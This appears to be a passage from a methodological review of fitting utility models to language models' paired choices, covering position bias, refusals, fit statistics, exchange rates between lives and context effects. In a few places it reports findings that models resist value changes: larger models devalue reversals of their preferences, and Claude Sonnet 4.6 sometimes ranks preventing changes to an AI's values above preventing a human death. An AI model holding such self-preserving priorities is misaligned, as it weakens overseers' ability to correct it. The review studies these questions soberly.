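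To check the method, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to the formula with a β of 0.0001, and another with a β of 0.0045. On new pairs, the method estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. It can therefore recover a utility function of this form when a language model has one, though this doesn't show that the original language models had one. The training also raised the reflexivity score from 0.84 to about 0.99, so position bias isn't inevitable in a language model.

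### How much position matters

Position bias can decide an answer even when the options differ. In one passage, Buchanan and Foster write that it affects only choices between identical portfolios, where it costs nothing. Their appendix contradicts this. They counted how often the open-weight models picked the same place in both orders, so that position settled the choice:

- When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, this never happened in 1,260 pairs.
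- When one had a higher return and the other a lower risk, it happened in 14% of pairs.
- When the two had equal utility according to the fitted formula, it happened in 42% of pairs.

The middle group matters most, because a researcher learns about trade-offs from exactly these questions.

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, found a more extreme case. They told Qwen3.5 models to answer as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, and to choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option gave an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit, and every pair involved a trade-off between the two. The choices depended largely on which option came first. They then compared how well two statistical models predicted choices on new pairs. One used only the order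 of the options, and the other also used the waiting times and hours. The extra information improved the predictions in only two of the six combinations of language model and role. In the other four, there was little evidence of any preference about waiting times or opening hours that a utility could describe.

If the first option is always labeled A, researchers can't tell whether a model tends to pick the first option or the letter A. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the tendency comes from the option's position rather than its letter, at least in their experiment.

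### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias more favourably. They argue that a language model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot state indifference directly, so it expresses indifference by always picking "A". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which correctly represents indifference.

Their clearest example is a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. They also report that, for many language models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging over orders. When a model had no clear preference between two options, it tended to favor the same letter across pairs, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

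However, a language model that prefers the car to $3,000 could give the same answers. Suppose the car's logit is 10 higher than the money's at $1,000, 1 higher at $3,000 and 10 lower at $10,000. Suppose also that being Option A adds 5 to an option's logit. The model would then choose the car with these probabilities:

| Sum of money | Car listed as A | Car listed as B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.993 |
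| $3,000 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| $10,000 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

This reproduces the whole pattern, including the answer "A" in both orders at $3,000. But without the bias, this language model would choose the car over $3,000 in 73% of cases. Its probabilities of choosing the car in the two orders, 0.998 and 0.018, average 0.51, which looks like indifference. GPT-4o's answers therefore show that its preference at $3,000 was weaker than its position bias, not that it had no preference.

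The improvement in held-out accuracy also doesn't show whether the order effect came from indifference or from a constant bias. Utilities attached to outcomes can't predict an effect of order, so removing that effect from the data should improve the fit in either case.

Buchanan and Foster's results for identical portfolios are better evidence for the indifference claim. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity score of 0.001 implies an average position bias of at least 7.6 logits in either direction, compared with an average of only about 1.4 on pairs of different portfolios. Gemma 4 shows an even larger contrast. A constant bias would have the same size in both cases, so position seems to affect these language models' answers more when nothing else distinguishes the options. Part of the contrast could arise because opposite biases cancel out in the average over different portfolios. Even if cancellation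 explains none of the contrast, a weak preference can produce the same answers as no preference.

A researcher could test whether "always A" expresses indifference by adding "no preference" as a third answer. If it does, a language model should choose "no preference" for the pairs in which it previously chose by position, and rarely for the others.

### Averaging the shares or estimating the bias

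Averaging the shares from both orders usually preserves the ranking of the options but distorts the gaps between them. This table shows the distortion for the same bias of 5.

| True gap in logits | Share without bias | Average share over both orders | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 51% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 88% | 52% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 98% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 3.72 |

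A gap of 8 is eight times as large as a gap of 1, but after averaging it appears about 120 times as large. Averaging replaces the logistic curve with one that is nearly flat until the gap approaches the size of the bias. Every pair still has the same link function, so a test of strong stochastic transitivity wouldn't detect the problem. A small bias distorts the gaps much less.

The alternative is to put position into the statistical model. If b is the advantage of being listed first, then

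P(first option chosen) = F(v(first) − v(second) + b).

With a logistic link, this means averaging the log-odds instead of the shares. In the car and $3,000 example, the log-odds of choosing the car are 6 when it comes first and −4 when it comes second. Their average, 1, is the true gap, and half their difference, 5, is the bias. For the kayak, the same calculation gives a share of 79% instead of 75%.

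Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to each pair separately, so it works even if the bias varies from pair to pair. A single value of b for all pairs is a stronger assumption, and their results suggest that it can fail. For Qwen 3 8B, they estimated b at 0.3 in favour of the first option on one set of pairs, but at about 1 in favour of the second on pairs drawn at random.

The correction also needs precise probabilities. With ten answers in each order, there is an 81% chance that the language model in the example would choose the car every time it comes first and never when it comes second. From those 20 answers, the researcher could conclude only that the gap is smaller than the bias. To estimate the gap, the researcher would have to compare the car and the money with other outcomes, or read the logits if the developer makes them available.

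### Refusals, ties and conflict

A language model may also refuse to choose. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether it would rather save X or Y, and it answers "X" 40 times, "Y" 10 times, and declines 50 times. If the researcher discards the refusals, the share for X is 80%, which assumes the missing answers would have split the same way. Counting each refusal as half a win for each option gives 65%. If the model had answered every time, the share could have been anywhere from 40% to 90%.

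Reading the logits can hide refusals, because the odds between "A" and "B" can look normal even when most of the probability is on the first word of a refusal. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score helps detect this. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the letters, but these may not all be refusals, since some language models put formatting symbols before an answer.

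Some choice models allow ties. In the one Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, the chooser names a winner only if the difference between the two utilities exceeds a threshold. With a logistic link, a gap of 1 between the mean utilities and a threshold of 1, the better option wins 50% of the time, the other wins 12%, and the remaining 38% are ties. The analyst can then keep ties in the data instead of counting each as a win for one side.

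A tie can mean either indifference or conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with a runaway trolley. Someone deciding whether it should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich has little reason to choose either, while someone choosing between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides.

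In their model, the chooser adds up the reasons for each option separately. She is indifferent if both totals are small, and conflicted if both are large and nearly equal. Suppose the totals are 0.02 and 0.02 for one pair of options, and 0.45 and 0.45 for another. The difference is zero in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model that uses only the difference predicts a 50–50 split for each. A researcher who sees only forced choices would record the same data point for both pairs.

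People do seem to experience this sort of indecision. Flanigan and Si studied interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. This measure is generous, since people also hedge about choices they find fairly easy. Eight of the 20 people showed signs in at least two of their three choices.

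Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person weighed five features of the candidates, and a learning program estimated the weights from pairwise choices. When undecided, the simulated people answered at random, followed a bias, or decided by a single feature, but the program treated these answers like any others. This made the estimated weights much less accurate on some measures and only slightly less accurate on others. When people could report that they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions. This was true even when a single answer covered both indifference and conflict, because a report of indecision indicates that the two sides are close, whereas a forced choice between them is nearly random.

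These simulations used invented people whose indecision followed Flanigan and Si's own model, and the program was usually given the threshold for how close the two sides had to be before someone became undecided. A researcher studying a language model would have to estimate that threshold. The language model's reports of indecision might also reflect training to sound neutral on sensitive subjects, in which case they would not measure its preferences any more directly than "always A" does.

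## Utilities estimated for language models and how well they fit

Most recent studies of language models' utilities follow the method that Mazeika and colleagues set out in *Utility Engineering*. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to a devastating asteroid impact. They fitted Case III, which gives each outcome its own dispersion, to the choices of 23 language models, 18 of them open-weight and five proprietary.

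Their program starts with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. It then repeatedly refits the utility model and asks about pairs with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. By default it covers 2n log2(n) pairs for n outcomes, or about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs when there are 500 outcomes. Asking about each pair ten times in each order requires roughly 180,000 answers from each language model. An optional last step adds the fitted model's confident predictions to the data and fits once more, which tends to reinforce the scale already found.

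The language models came out in 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Later studies confirmed that a single scale also predicts most choices made by newer language models, but raised doubts about how stable the scale is.

### How many choices the utilities predict

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted its majority choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs. The same utility model had an accuracy of 50.3% when fitted to a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy generally rose with a language model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation about 0.76).

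This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices follow an order. But accuracy measures only whether the option with the higher mean utility won the majority, so a fit with 92% accuracy could still get the sizes of the gaps between utilities badly wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues also report GPT-4o's average confidence, which is the share of answers that went to the more often chosen option in each pair, averaged over pairs. It was 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for the random chooser. The random chooser's figure exceeds 50% because 20 random answers rarely split exactly 10–10, so one option usually leads by chance.

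Accuracy also rises with the proportion of lopsided pairs, and a list that includes both a coffee mug and an asteroid impact contains many of them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much this matters. Autenrieth developed 48 teaching principles with a panel of education experts. For each principle, he wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios in German, five times in each order. The fitted Thurstone model predicted 92.79% of the pairs correctly.

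GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 7,606 of the pairs, or 74%. If the fitted model predicted all of these correctly, it predicted only 1,948 of the other 2,690 correctly, or 72%. Many of those 2,690 were 5–5 ties, with no majority to predict. (The paper gives the number of ties as 1,018 in one place, but a percentage elsewhere implies about 1,800.) Autenrieth describes no held-out pairs, so his accuracy figure seems to come from the same answers he used for fitting. This probably raised the figure only slightly, because the model has only 286 free parameters and was fitted to so many pairs.

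The estimated utilities ranged from −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, to 6.62, for automatically adapting material for a visually impaired learner. These extreme values are less informative than they look, because when an option wins or loses nearly every comparison, its fitted utility depends heavily on the fitting procedure.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, report lower accuracy. They asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between films from a list of 200, identified only by title and year. Bradley–Terry utilities predicted between 69% and 83% of held-out comparisons. After an initial phase, their program favoured pairs of closely matched films, which are harder to predict, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the choices between films were less orderly than GPT-4o's choices between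 outcomes.

They also compared each accuracy with the maximum possible given how consistently the language model answers. If a language model gives its majority answer 90% of the time, no prediction can match more than 90% of its individual answers. The fitted utilities reached 82% to 90% of this maximum.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) set aside 5% of all pairs in each topic (459 to 701 pairs) for testing before adaptively selecting from the rest. An accuracy of 90% on 459 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy between language models could still be due to chance.

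### Counting cycles

Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. They report that the probability fell below 1% for the largest language models, which is hard to reconcile with the log probability of −1.61 they give for GPT-4o. That value is about 2.5% in base 10 and 20% in natural logarithms. They give −0.484 for a random chooser, which is 33% in base 10, although coin flips produce cycles in 25% of triples. The measure may therefore not be a simple count of majority cycles.

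Autenrieth found only 22 cycles in 10,000 random triples of teaching scenarios. This is far below the 25% expected from coin flips, but that is an easy standard to beat. Three options far apart in utility will almost never form a cycle, even if the chooser is quite noisy about close pairs. Autenrieth's list probably produced many such triples, because it deliberately included scenarios that contradict accepted principles.

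It is better to compare the real choices with choices simulated from the fitted model, as Jee and Shaw did for films. Cycles made up 3.8% to 12.7% of the triples in the real choices and 16.1% to 19.9% in the simulated ones. They conclude that the real choices were more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

Jee and Shaw observed fewer cycles than we would expect if the prediction errors of the fitted film utilities were independent departures from one true order. If each answer independently departs from that order with probability e, the share of triples that form a cycle is e(1 − e). The fitted utilities mispredicted 17% to 31% of held-out comparisons, so under this assumption we would expect cycles in about 14% to 21% of triples.

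The errors must therefore be related to each other. Imprecise estimates could explain this, since placing a single film too high produces several wrong predictions without creating any cycle in the choices. The language models might also combine several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues proposed. In either case, independent logistic noise poorly describes how these answers varied. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so there was little random variation.

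### A near-perfect score for random rankings

Some measures of fit are high even when there is no order to find. The near-perfect fit that Revelle got for 100 random rankings, mentioned earlier, refers to this index:

1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared observed shares)

A residual is the difference between an observed share and the fitted one. Each of Revelle's rankings contained five options, and he concludes that a better test is needed.

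The index came out so close to 1 because it is high even when no scale values are estimated. Suppose we give all five options the same scale value, which predicts a share of 50% for every pair. With 100 random rankings, each observed share has a standard error of 5 percentage points around 50%, so the average squared residual is about 0.05², or 0.0025. The average squared share is about 0.25, so the index is about 1 − 0.0025/0.25, or 0.99. Estimating the scale values brings it even closer to 1.

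The index is high because it measures the observed shares from zero. If we measured them from 50% instead, predicting 50% for every pair would score zero. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this particular flaw, since it was 50.3% for Mazeika and colleagues' random chooser.

### Testing whether the misfit is due to chance

Mosteller proposed a chi-square test for Case V in 1951. It asks whether the observed shares differ from the fitted ones by more than sampling error would produce. The test has three steps:

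1. Convert every observed and fitted share p into the angle arcsin √p, in radians. With n comparisons per pair, the sampling variance of this angle is about 1/(4n), whatever the share.
2. Add up the squared differences between the observed and fitted angles, and multiply the total by 4n.
3. Compare the result with a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of options.

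In the earlier example with A, B and C, the observed shares were 80%, 70% and 90%, and averaging the deviates gave fitted shares of 79.2%, 69.0% and 90.5%. With ten comparisons per pair, the statistic is about 0.01. It would have to exceed 3.84 to reject the model at the 5% level, so chance easily explains the misfit.

Now suppose the same shares came from 10,000 comparisons per pair. The statistic would be about 11, and we would reject Case V even though no fitted share is wrong by more than about one percentage point. The test can detect a misfit, but we have to look at the residuals to decide whether it matters. With few comparisons, a seriously wrong model can pass.

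The test must be applied to language models with care because the approximation is poor for shares near 0% or 100%, which are common in their answers. Averaging over both orders can also remove the variation that the test assumes. For example, a language model that always answers "A" gives each option exactly 10 wins out of 20 every time.

### Checking the sizes of the gaps

Calibration tests the predicted shares directly. We group held-out pairs by the share that the fitted model predicts and check whether the observed shares match. For example, suppose the model predicts a 90% share for the option it ranks higher in each of 100 pairs, but those options win only 75% of the answers on average. The model could still predict the majority choice with 100% accuracy. But under Case V, its utility gaps would be 1.81 dispersions, while the observed share implies gaps of about 0.95.

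Calibration therefore matters more than accuracy if we want to use the gaps between utilities, although the main figures reported for outcomes, teaching scenarios and films are all accuracies. Calibration also has weaknesses. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group, and the normal and logistic links predict such similar shares that both could look well calibrated. A useless fitted model that predicts 50% for every pair would also be calibrated if we listed the two options in each pair in random order.

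Lotteries provide a check that depends less on the noise. Suppose the fitted utilities of receiving nothing and receiving $100 are −1 and 1. A chooser who maximizes expected utility should give a 50–50 lottery between them a utility of 0. Mazeika and colleagues had language models compare lotteries with other outcomes, estimated the lotteries' utilities, and measured how far they were from the expected utilities.

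The errors were smaller for language models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). Mazeika and colleagues found a weaker trend (correlation −0.68) for uncertain events whose probabilities the question didn't state. In one example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

This test goes beyond accuracy because stretching the utility scale unevenly would leave the predicted majorities unchanged but would generally make the lotteries fail. But the correlations only show that more capable language models have smaller errors, and small language models may do badly because they handle probabilities badly. A lottery's utility should also fall between those of its best and worst outcomes, so even a crude placement in the middle would be partly right.

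### Utilities in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the language models. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, on a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probes predicted the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. The probes' predictions of choices were barely better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B they were almost as accurate as those of the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

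Because a probe receives one outcome at a time, its success suggests that some of the relevant information is present before the language model compares a particular pair, which fits a random-utility model. However, activations contain a lot of information about what a text means, including whether an event is good or bad for people, and that alone would help predict the choices. To show that the language model uses this information when it chooses, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the choices change as predicted.

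### Politics, patience and changes of values

Larger language models also had utilities more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute this to overlapping training data. Some of the similarity may reflect competence, because any language model that understands the questions is likely to prefer receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact.

In a separate comparison of political values, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals. They also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The language models answering as themselves mostly clustered together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Because different instructions can produce very different utilities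 from the same language model, a fitted scale describes the model together with its prompt.

To measure patience, they offered language models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, and estimated the sum at which the choices would split evenly. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. Their main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

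Another experiment added outcomes in which the language model would reverse one of its current preferences. Larger language models tended to give lower utilities to reversals of stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues call this a decline in corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to one's values, but note that it doesn't show that current language models actively resist such changes.

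They also showed that training can change the utilities. They used a language model to simulate the votes of US citizens with varied backgrounds, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match those votes. On new questions, Llama's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### How exchange rates work

Some of the most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between lives. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues first estimated utilities for different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in different countries. They then fitted a curve for each good:

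U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the quantity, a is how quickly utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. Quantities of goods X and Y are worth the same when

a(X) ln N(X) + b(X) = a(Y) ln N(Y) + b(Y).

If both goods have the same slope a, one unit of X is worth exp((b(X) − b(Y))/a) units of Y. Using this formula, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

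A tenfold exchange rate between lives in two countries may reflect only a mild preference. In an invented example, if the slope a is 0.2 for both countries, a tenfold rate requires a utility gap of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. With dispersions of 1, the language model would then choose one life in the favoured country over one life in the other 63% of the time. A steeper slope would require a stronger preference for the same rate.

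| Slope a | Gap needed for a tenfold rate | Share choosing the favoured country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 79% |
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 95% |

The last column also shows how often the language model would choose to save ten lives instead of one in the same country. With a slope of 0.2, it would do so only 63% of the time. So the tenfold exchange rate comes from a modest preference between countries combined with very little sensitivity to the number of lives. If the slope fell to 0.1 while the preference between single lives stayed the same, with a gap of 0.46, the exchange rate would rise from 10 to 100.

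The strength of a preference also depends on the dispersions. If they were 0.2 instead of 1, the same gap of 0.46 would mean a 95% preference. We can't tell which case applies from an exchange rate alone, so it would help if researchers also reported the choice shares behind it.

Small errors in the utilities can also produce large errors in the rate. If the gap of 0.46 has a standard error of 0.2 and we treat the slope as known, the 95% interval for the exchange rate runs from about 1.4 to 71. The logarithmic curve also adds some error. Mazeika and colleagues dropped goods whose mean squared error around the curve exceeded 0.05, which still allows a typical miss of 0.22. At a slope of 0.2, that miss changes the rate by a factor of 3.

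If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between the goods depends on the quantity. Suppose b is zero for both goods, and a is 0.2 for X and 0.3 for Y. One unit of X is then worth one unit of Y, but 1,000 units of X are worth 100 of Y.

A useful first check is whether a language model consistently values saving more lives over saving fewer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* checks this for people of the same religion or country and for animals of the same species, using the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility. A high correlation would show that utility rises with the number saved, but not that it rises steeply enough to give a reliable exchange rate.

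The meaning of the options is also unclear. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt describes them as "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't say that choosing one group means losing the other. In online discussion of the paper, a critic reworded the prompt and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika replied that the new wording could imply different states of the world, and that the exchange rates were much closer to 1 when a language model reasoned before answering. Both points make it harder to treat the original rates as general facts about how GPT-4o values lives.

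### Asking again in different words

A fitted scale should give similar results when researchers repeat the study. Jee and Shaw set thresholds for this before analysing their film data, and all the language models they tested met them.

| Check | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same question ten times | Majority answer at least 95% of the time | 95.9% to 100% |
| Rankings from five separate runs | Average rank correlation above 0.80 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
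| Rankings from three similar wordings | Average rank correlation above 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.88 |

The three wordings asked which film the language model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. Jee and Shaw tried these on only four of the eight models. The correlations between wordings were about as high as those between runs with the same wording, so most of the differences may come from estimation error.

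Asking which film to recommend to a general audience produced rankings that correlated only about 0.26 to 0.31 with those from the other questions. Jee and Shaw expected this, because a film can be excellent and still be a poor recommendation for most people. But it means we can't use the film scale to infer what the same language model would recommend.

The repeated-question result probably overstates how consistent the answers were in the main study. The lowest held-out accuracy was 69%, and every accuracy was at least 82% of its maximum, so the maximum for that language model was at most about 84%, well below 95.9%. The main study used many closely matched films and varied which one came first, and either could have made the answers less consistent.

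In the film rankings, critically acclaimed films with little commercial success beat commercial hits without critical acclaim in 66% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the language model. Average user ratings on IMDb were the strongest single predictor of a film's utility. The utilities therefore reflect something about the films beyond the consistency of the language models' answers. The results don't show whether the language models learned these preferences from critics, audiences or people who rated their answers during training.

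Mazeika and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and wording, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. They report high correlations between the mean utilities in all these cases.

High correlations are easier to get when the outcomes range from very good to very bad, and a high correlation across the whole scale can still leave individual exchange rates very unstable. For example, if utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between two wordings is 0.96, the utility of a typical outcome still shifts by about 0.28 from one wording to the other. With a slope of 0.2, a shift of that size in one good would change its exchange rate by a factor of about 4.

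### News articles, school essays and Reddit posts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a bigger change than rewording by varying the task. Five language models chose between every pair of 50 outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The language models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstone model for each context.

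The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average across models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts. Rankings within a single category, such as human lives, sometimes changed much more than the overall ranking. For Qwen3 30B, the lowest correlation between two contexts was 0.42 for human lives, compared with 0.89 for world events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

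With Claude Sonnet 4.6, outcomes were compared separately for deaths in each of seven world regions. When the task was a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the regions. For the video script, it did so for two regions. It did so for none in the other three contexts, including the neutral one, so a test using only the neutral context would have missed this.

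Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. They calculated each rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's mean utility by another's, whereas *Utility Engineering* fitted logarithmic curves. A ratio like this is very sensitive to changes in the denominator when the denominator is near zero. If A has a utility of 1 and B's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 10 to 3.3.

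Sampling error also makes the highest of five estimates larger than the lowest, even if nothing has changed, so the factor of 2.47 does not measure the effect of context alone. The significant changes in rank are stronger evidence that context matters, because the researchers tested them against sampling error.

A companion experiment on preferences between countries compared the effects of context, paraphrasing, and temperature. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for temperature. This helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues found stable utilities under minor changes in wording while Trhlik and colleagues found important shifts between tasks.

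These shifts could mean that a language model's preferences change with the task, but when it writes a Reddit post, it may instead be choosing what it expects the user to want in the post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. Either one limits what we can infer from utilities fitted in a single context.

Developers have also begun to use paired choices in their own assessments. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that accompanied the model, found that paired preferences changed substantially with who asked and how. They caution that the test covered only one family of language models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The tasks a language model appears to prefer may therefore depend on whether a user, a researcher or the developer asks.

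## Whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

Held-out accuracy measures how well fitted utilities predict further answers to the same kind of question. The new questions have the same wording and answer format as those used for fitting, and usually the same list of options. Anything that affects all the answers in the same way therefore helps the prediction, even if it affects nothing else the chooser does. Suppose a survey asks commuters to choose between hypothetical trips, and they favour trips that sound green because they want to make a good impression. The fitted model will give green trips high utilities and predict further survey answers well, but it will overestimate how many people leave the car at home.

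A stronger test uses the utilities to predict a different behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest language models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time when answering in free text, but free text changes only the format of the answer.

Fitted utilities can also predict a person's behaviour even if the outcomes they rank don't motivate her to work for them. Someone who ranks five charities in a survey may give a friend advice that matches her ranking, yet never work an extra hour to get more money for her favourite.

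### Forecasting a railway before it ran

McFadden tested his models on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), he recalls that his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, while BART was under construction, and modelled how their choices depended on things like waiting times and the distance to a bus stop. The team used the models to forecast how people would get to work once the trains were running, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

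| Journey to work | Forecast | Share in 1975 | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. It was loosely based on a "gravity model", which estimates the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them.

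McFadden admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The models overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so they understated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also overestimated bus use. The forecasts for the four kinds of journey were off by 2 percentage points on average, so the error of only 0.1 points for BART must be partly luck. Still, even an error of 2 points would have been much smaller than the official forecast's.

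This test was demanding because the railway was a new option and people had to spend their own time and money. But the team had fitted its models to choices about real trips, whereas the utilities of language models come from answers to hypothetical questions. McFadden writes, however, that well-structured hypothetical questions have since greatly improved forecasts of demand for new products.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

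In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether language models produce better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted Thurstone utilities to the choices of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes came from four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies.

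The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. Within a single religion, country or species, utility almost always rose with the number saved.

Zhou and Ackerman then told each language model that it was entering a writing competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, such as saving 60 giant pandas. A matching prompt offered an outcome from the bottom third. (All seven models ranked saving one cockroach near the bottom.) The tasks were to write a persuasive essay, an abstract for a grant proposal or a report on the causes of a technical incident, or to translate a Chinese passage into English.

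Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and could declare a tie. The table shows how often the version named first won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Appeal to effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
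| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The judges' verdicts are paired comparisons too, so we can put these effects on Thurstone's scale. Under Case V, the appeal to effort improved the writing by about 1.04 dispersions, and the high-utility outcomes improved it by 0.04. Even the top of the interval for high-utility outcomes, 53.6%, corresponds to 0.13 dispersions, an eighth of the effect of the appeal to effort. These figures are rough because they pool different tasks and leave out ties, which made up 54% of the 8,400 high–low pairs.

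The results for individual language models are less conclusive. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable advantage for high-utility outcomes in any of the 28 combinations of language model and task. But each combination has only about 138 pairs on average, excluding ties, so high-utility texts would have to win about 63% of them to count as reliably better after the correction for 28 tests. A language model that wrote slightly better for the outcomes it preferred could easily go unnoticed.

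### What the other comparisons exclude

The appeal to effort shows that the tasks left room for improvement and that the judges could detect it. Both versions of the prompt promised funding for healthcare at a children's hospital, but only one ended by telling the language model to use "the maximum care and effort available". Adding this instruction reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations.

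Part of this improvement may be due to length, since the judges tended to prefer longer texts. On average, the appeal lengthened essays by 17 words and incident reports by 66, while high-utility outcomes lengthened them by 0.3 and 1.6 words. But even after an adjustment for length, the appeal improved features such as the depth of argument in essays and the fluency of translations.

Zhou and Ackerman also compared the high-utility texts with those written for the children's hospital without an appeal to effort. The high-utility texts won 48.6% of the time. The appeal to effort had improved on the same baseline, so the models weren't already writing as well as they could in the high-utility condition.

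Larger gaps in fitted utility also didn't reliably lead to more wins for the high-utility text, and letting the language models reason before writing made no difference on the essay task.

The researchers also tested the language models on maths and coding problems. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7% of problems for high-utility outcomes, 59.5% for low-utility ones and 57.3% with no incentive. These results add little evidence about motivation. According to a forum post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a strongly worded prompt to try harder didn't raise scores on that benchmark either, so the models may have had no more effort to give.

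### Why a preferred outcome might make no difference

Suppose a language model did try to bring about the outcomes it prefers. The expected benefit of writing a better text would be

q × b × [u(X) − u(0)],

where q is how much the better text raises its chance of winning, b is the chance that the sponsor really pays, u(X) is the utility of the promised outcome, and u(0) is the utility of nothing happening. A null result could arise because q or b is close to zero, or because the language model doesn't weigh outcomes in this way when it writes.

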